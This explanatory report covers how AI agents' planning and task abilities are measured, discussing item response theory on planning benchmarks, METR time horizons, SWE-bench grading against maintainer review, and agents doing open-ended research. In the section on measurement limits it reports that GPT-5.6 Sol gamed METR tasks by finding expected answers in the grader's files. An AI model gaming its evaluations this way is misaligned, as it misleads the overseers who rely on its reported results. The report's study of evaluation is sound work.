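A better test would be whether models with high general scores also do well on a new benchmark of something unusual. Such a benchmark is hard to choose because most training data is unpublished. Epoch AI also suspects a selection effect, in which benchmarks attract attention because the best models fail them.

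The distinction matters less to a firm that wants an agent for common office work. Developers have probably trained for that work whichever explanation is right, so a high general score is a reasonable guide. For a job that no developer has prepared for, the score is useful only to the extent that the deep explanation is true.

### Two abilities within planning

Even planning may not be one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) applied item response theory (IRT) to ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that breaks planning into eight subtasks. The benchmark has 1,040 questions, 130 per subtask, drawn from 13 PDDL domains. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

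| Subtask | What the model must work out | Main ability involved |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are legal now | Judging single steps |
| Progression | What an action changes | Judging single steps |
| Validation | Whether a given plan works | Judging single steps |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer | Some of both |
| Justification | Which steps of a plan are unnecessary | Little of either |
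| Reachability | Which facts can ever become true | Judging what is reachable |
| Action reachability | Which actions can ever become legal | Judging what is reachable |
| Landmarks | Which facts every successful plan must make true | Judging what is reachable |

They tested three families of open models (Qwen, Gemma and Granite) in three conditions. The model answered directly in the first and reasoned step by step in the second. In the third, a harness gave it files in which to record the states it had visited, those it had yet to explore, dead ends and possible answers.

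Huang and colleagues then compared formulas with one to four abilities. The version they preferred has two, and multiplies the chances of success on each:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of handling the single steps in a question and a 0.3 chance of handling reachability. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Perfecting its judgement of single steps would raise this only to 0.30, while doubling its chance on reachability would raise it to 0.54. If one ability could compensate for the other, we would multiply the odds instead of the probabilities, giving 9 × 0.43 ≈ 3.9, or a 0.79 chance of answering correctly.

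The formula correctly predicted 84.7% of the answers held back from the fitting when it used one ability, 86.1% with two and 86.3% with four. Standard measures that penalise extra complexity favoured two abilities. The improvement over one was real but small, so a single planning score would still predict most of the answers.

The evidence that the abilities can't compensate for each other is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They point out that a compensating formula with two abilities did hardly any better than a formula with one. But the two-ability formula adds the abilities and compares the total with the question's difficulty. Two numbers that appear only as a sum work like one number, so the formula had almost no chance of doing better. A fairer test would include a compensating formula that lets some questions depend more on one ability than the other, which the main comparison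 doesn't.

The two abilities responded very differently to size and reasoning. These are the estimated effects on the formula's ability scale:

| Change | Judging single steps | Judging what is reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Harness with files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

This contrast is better evidence for two abilities than the small gain in prediction, because if there were only one ability, all the scores should have improved. Prompting models to think about reachability and landmarks didn't help consistently either. It improved most of the Qwen models' results on those subtasks but worsened all three Gemma models' results.

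### What the second ability might be

Huang and colleagues call the second ability "structural enumeration", or working through the situations that could arise. To test this, they gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of every reachable situation, and its score on the reachability subtask rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35.4%, mostly because the program described or searched the puzzle incorrectly.

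The list made much less difference on the other two subtasks that supposedly need this ability. The action reachability score rose from 6.9% to 10.0%, and the landmarks score fell from 53.8% to 52.3%. A memory of earlier attempts, which had nothing to do with enumeration, raised the landmarks score to 65.4%. The three subtasks may therefore be hard for different reasons.

Part of the difficulty may come from having to write out an answer. When the models only had to answer yes or no, their accuracy on action reachability rose from about 3% to 63%, although guessing would get about half the questions right. Applicability also involves listing legal actions, and under the formula it is harder on the second ability than reachability or landmarks. The second ability may partly be skill at finding and listing answers, whatever the question is about.

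In some failures, the models apparently had the relevant information but did not use it. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right 50% of the time. The gap was especially large for progression, which belongs to the first ability. The classifier was often wrong on reachability subtasks, which suggests that the models did not have the answer in an easily readable form.

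The study included no proprietary models and none larger than 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may improve at larger sizes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with disguised puzzles doesn't show whether it does, because a model can often find a working plan without proving that anything is impossible. Weakness at judging reachability would help explain why the agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues rarely recognised impossible tasks.

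### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

If abilities are partly separate, a profile of several scores should predict success on a new task better than the average of those scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 LLMs in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They posted the study in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

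The researchers chose 18 kinds of demand in advance, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. An LLM then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand, from 0 to 5 or more. A model's ability for each demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In the study's simplified example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2.

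The published predictions come from separate programs, called assessors, rather than directly from these profiles. Zhou and colleagues trained one assessor for each LLM to learn which combinations of demands that LLM could handle. They measured each assessor's accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

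| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Across all 15 models, the assessor that used the 18 demand ratings had a weighted average of 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. An assessor that used a numerical summary of each question's text instead scored 0.74 and 0.48, and a fine-tuned LLM scored 0.79 and 0.69. The demand ratings therefore gave a larger advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks.

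*ADeLe*, Microsoft's announcement of the work, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not the percentage of correct predictions and was measured on new questions from familiar tasks.

The results support using several scales but not necessarily 18, since an assessor with only the six most informative did about as well. The larger drop for o1 is a concern because today's agents run on reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute it partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Another limitation is that their tests used written questions, whereas an agent's success depends on its tools and on what happens during the task.

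*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) built profiles of agents in social situations that mix cooperation and conflict. On held-out data, the profiles predicted scores better than each agent's average score did.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (April 2026) made similar predictions for coding agents in *Agent Psychometrics*. They gave each agent a single ability score, the sum of one number for its LLM and one for its harness, and estimated each task's difficulty from its description, tests, reference solution and existing code. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 for new pairings of an LLM and a harness that had each appeared separately in the training data. On two benchmarks left out of the training data, their best method had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 for a baseline that used only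 the LLM's average success rate.

When they instead fitted the difficulties to the agents' actual results, one ability score per agent was enough to predict those results with an AUROC of 0.91 on both benchmarks. This figure overstates predictive accuracy because the difficulties were fitted to the same results they were used to predict. Still, it suggests that a single ability explains much of how agents perform on coding tasks, and that the main obstacle to prediction is estimating how hard a new task will be before any agent has tried it.

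## Task length as a measure of ability

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Between 2023 and 2026, the longest measured horizons on software and research tasks grew from a few minutes to at least 16 hours. This growth looks like strong evidence of better planning if long tasks need more planning than short ones, but length only loosely predicts which tasks an agent will fail, and horizons for some other kinds of work have been far shorter.

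### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus) describes one long task, in which a programmer has to match payments that arrive from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

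METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length and tests agents. METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)), whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. The agent then attempts each task six times.

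Next, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful historical example. In December 2025, on the original set of tasks, it had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β = ln 4 / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405. The formula then gives the chance of success for any other length:

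| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A task shorter than the horizon isn't necessarily safe to hand over. A firm that needed 80% reliability from Opus 4.5 would have had to stick to tasks like METR's that take people under half an hour.

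These numbers are much less precise than they look. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a METR post on its limitations that they had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The 80% horizon is even less reliable because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall, even if it is no worse at short tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

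### How well the trend holds up

The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and got the same long-run figure, but the estimated doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Some models' estimated horizons changed a lot. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320.

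The long-run trend can hold despite errors of this size because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. If every human time were 25% too long, every horizon would be 25% too long, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models will seem to have improved faster than they did.

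Treating every doubling as an equal step is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve where METR assumes a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour early the next year. Most of the doublings between them fell in the range where difficulty hardly rose, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may come from the scale.

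The improvement on software and research tasks is still large and real. Task length is a poor basis for ranking two models whose time horizons differ by 20%, and it is weak evidence of ability in other work.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates a desktop or website by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that completed 100-minute programming tasks half the time would therefore have the same success rate on computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes.

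These models could plan an hour of programming but could not handle an hour's worth of work at a desktop, which is a problem for treating the software horizon as a measure of general planning ability. However, planning may not have been the weak point, since an agent can plan perfectly and still fail because it misses a button. OSWorld, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate mouse clicks in 75% of failed examples.

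The gap between computer use and software tasks was measured on models from the first half of 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. METR found that computer use was improving at about the same rate as software, roughly two years behind. If both keep improving at the same rate, the ratio between their time horizons won't shrink. At one doubling every four months, a computer-use horizon of one to two and a half minutes in July 2025 would have grown to between 16 and 40 minutes by November 2026. This projection starts from a noisy estimate. OSWorld's published scores were too coarse for METR to estimate a slope, so it used the average slope from its software tasks, about 0.6.

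Agents were further behind on physical work. A post for METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's real-world time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Chollet gives this task as an example of broad generalisation.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans doesn't measure its difficulty for models. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a question about an hour of video needs no more steps than one about five minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, and METR's author could not explain the result.

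### Context, mess and automatic grading

METR times people who are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who wrote the code might finish the same task in twenty minutes, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to much less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the original study's list of differences. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with others, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalise a mistake. Moving a shop's customer records to a new system while staff are still editing them, with no way to undo a deletion, would differ from a typical METR task in most of these ways. Kwa, West and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier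 tasks in their study. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that failed even the tidy tasks would be much less likely to replace workers, but the horizon can't be read as a forecast of automation.

Automatic grading can miss faults that a person would catch, as software maintainers' reviews of agents' code show. Models are also likely to have been trained on similar tasks, because, as a METR author points out, "anything automatically gradable can be an RL environment". Developers can therefore train models on the same type of task without ever seeing METR's own. To avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build tasks that are more realistic than the companies' training environments, which is hard.

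Recent progress fits this concern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which uses a setup that recent RL training had not focused on, though there was too little data to be confident. In the small-model experiments, RL also raised scores much more on the kind of task used in training than on other kinds. Part of a rise in METR's horizon could therefore come from greater skill at well-specified programming tasks.

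### How agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI has since published results for tasks from its researchers' actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For comparison, an agent with a 16-hour horizon and METR's average slope should complete about 81% of three-hour tasks. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

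In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that horizon charts are badly misleading. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, and about nine minutes for similar data from Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a horizon of about four hours. Missing context could account for much of this gap, since Naam reports estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's typical programmer. The models and the ways of estimating task length also differ.

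Naam further argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the charts predict. OpenAI's table supports this at 80% reliability but not at 50%. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths for the two rows, one can fit METR's formula to each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

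The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents had become much better at long tasks they used to fail, but they had not become dependable on short ones. This calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, it shows how both sides can cite the same data, since progress has been rapid for people who want agents to attempt ambitious projects under supervision but very small for those who want to stop checking the work.

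### The limits of measurement in 2026

METR needs tasks that an agent fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and by February 2026 it was running out of them. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans take on them are more often guesses.

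In May, METR's task-length figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had. A lower bound like this can't show whether growth in task length has sped up or slowed down.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different difficulty in June, because it often cheated. It got tasks marked as done without doing them as intended, for example by finding the expected answer in the grader's files. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those attempts. Counting them as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every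 four months. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

Longer tasks would help with the ceiling but not with the cheating, and they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

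On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Even here, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

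### Does a longer task need more planning?

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they repeat. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, which requires revising a plan as each fix exposes a new problem. Each new problem makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

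Many projects fall between those two extremes. Building a booking website may take a programmer two days and be impossible to split up cleanly, yet consist almost entirely of steps that appear in thousands of tutorials. An agent could complete it by making few errors. Errors compound over many steps, as in Douglas and Bricken's calculation, so halving the agent's rate of uncorrected errors would roughly double its horizon, though its ability to plan may not have changed.

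METR's results suggest that accumulated slips are not the whole explanation. If Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of a fatal slip for each minute a task takes a human, and succeeded on half of 289-minute tasks, it should have succeeded on 94% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%. GPT-5's results are clearer because they don't depend on the shape of a curve. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its horizon at the time, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all succeed on only about one task in 64.

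The particular task matters a great deal, even among tasks of the same length in the same field. This fits the view that an agent's skills are partly separate and that some two-hour tasks need one it lacks. It also fits Kambhampati's retrieval view, if the tasks GPT-5 always solved were the ones most like its training data. Success rates by length can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would compare tasks that take people equally long, some made of familiar steps and others in which a discovery halfway through ruins the obvious plan. If agents' horizons were growing only on the familiar kind, longer horizons would be weak evidence of better planning.

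METR's "expenditure horizon" comes closer to testing sustained revision. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that it compares how much money a person and an agent need to achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR let six models continue from a heavily optimised record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

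In earlier tests, METR also found that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. One would expect this if agents carry out known methods quickly but gain less than people do from continued trial and error. The speedrun doesn't isolate planning, though, because contestants also need original ideas, and the contest's maintainer found many of the agents' ideas unoriginal.

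## Work that passes tests and work that experts accept

Most agent benchmarks, including the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, use a program to check whether the work is done. People who review the same work are harder to satisfy. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed one benchmark's tests. When agents wrote papers on two unpublished research questions, the researchers behind those questions rejected both papers.

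### How SWE-bench grades a code change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a fault in such a project (an issue) or propose a code change to fix it. The project's maintainers review each proposal and decide whether to merge it into the official code. Every SWE-bench problem is an issue that a person has already fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

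The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent can't see, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

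Some of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on this smaller set was 80.9%.

### What the maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of what this score means in practice. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 written by people. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, though the style may sometimes have revealed it. It asked them to review as they normally would but to overlook a lack of new tests, which favoured the agents. The main results cover changes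 that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted all the others as rejected.

The human changes were the original fixes, which the projects had merged years or months earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and a project's standards can change. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

corrected rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68.

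If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate was 50%, because they accepted 68% of the original fixes. This correction treats the original fixes as the best that anyone could do under the same review. If the maintainers recognised some of those fixes, which were already part of their projects, and judged them more leniently, the 68% is too high and the corrected rates are too low.

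After the correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points without it. The results were very similar when METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes under the tests and about 8 minutes under the maintainers' judgments.

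Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The least serious was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some changes broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the issue despite passing tests written to check whether they did.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more test-passing changes that did not work. Opus 4 got changes accepted barely more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

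There is much less evidence that the gap was growing. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to be narrowing.

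METR cautions that the results don't prove the agents lack an ability. Each agent had one attempt and never received the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. The study does show that a test score overstates how much of an agent's work is usable as delivered. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current agents. The tasks were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines.

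### Tests that are too strict or too lax

Tests can also fail good work. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In one problem, the agent had to make a tool called pyreverse read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem correctly with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. In one case, the human fix dealt with three issues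 at once, and the agent was told about only one of them.

OpenAI picked the problems that looked most suspicious, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to 82 problems, so the rate across all 500 is at least 16%.

In its study, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that such errors are more common on the hardest problems, which would make the true gap somewhat smaller than 24 points. But the maintainers' rejections of changes that passed the tests don't depend on this assumption.

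OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory.

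OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review with five engineers per task identified 249.

Many of the faults were the same as before, but some tests were too lax and would pass an incomplete fix. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. In some of those cases the model's work may be incomplete, and in others it may have guessed or remembered a detail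 that the task never stated.

### Research without an answer key

Code can be checked with tests, but open-ended research has no fixed answer, so someone has to judge whether the question was answered well. In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The researchers who wrote those papers then marked the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

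One question was whether an LLM's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal parameters. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN, an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, without access to the correct answers for those data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional money for graphics processors, and web access. It could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

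The agents did almost all of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Both sets of authors thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

Even so, the authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their objections were fairly specific:

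- The evidence was poorly chosen. The personality agent's traits looked hand-picked, its training data were small with little justification, and one of its measures may have been circular. The TabPFN agent relied mainly on artificial changes to data, and its detector did much worse on real ones (an AUROC of 0.60, down from 0.76).
- The conclusions went beyond the results. After a few of TabPFN's internal signals failed to work as an alarm, the agent concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who wrote the original paper with colleagues, called this "a huge leap".
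- The papers added little to earlier work.
- The writing was so dense and hedged that the reviewers struggled to tell what the agent had done and which results mattered.

According to the logs, the personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why they had failed. Both agents tended to drop their most ambitious idea after a small, weak experiment, which left them with a less interesting one. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

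More feedback didn't help. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the authors later made. For example, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not rule out a better one, almost exactly as Nguyen did. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. However, the AI reviewer was more lenient than the authors, usually giving a "weak reject", and it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones.

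Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. The agent did find a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. These results make it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures.

Two research questions are a tiny sample. The human authors knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on their versions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. Their collaborators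 disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion.

Some of the same researchers had earlier used an older Claude model in a similar setup to build and release an iPhone app without help. The engineering skills carried over to the research projects but were not enough to produce good research.

### Professional tasks with hidden answers

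*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from chest X-rays to mechanical design. More than 250 professionals helped build it, and contributors submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the relevant professional software and can use both typed commands and the mouse.

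Experts supplied the tasks and reference answers, but a program usually marks the work. For a machined part, a script first checks that the cutting tool would not collide with anything, then measures how closely the surface matches the expert's version. The benchmark includes only tasks with a checkable result, such as "reproduce this game" rather than "design a game with monsters". It therefore tests professional skills in unfamiliar fields, but doesn't show how well agents do when many different answers could be good.

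In the June paper, GPT-5.5 in Codex had the highest overall pass rate, 24.0%. On the easiest of three task groups, it fully completed 38.1% of tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 64.7%. It completed no tasks in the hardest group, where no other combination of model and harness completed more than one task in 38.

Scores have since risen a lot. For the first version of the benchmark, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported GPT-5.6 Sol's result in July, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* lists newer models. Snorkel AI is a company that helps to fund the benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives results on a revised set of 122 tasks:

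| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 45.9% |

Comparing the 24.0% with the 45.9% would exaggerate the improvement, because Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored higher on the revised tasks than on the original ones. On the original tasks alone, the best score in the table rose by about 14 points after June. That is rapid progress, but even Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed fewer than half of the tasks.

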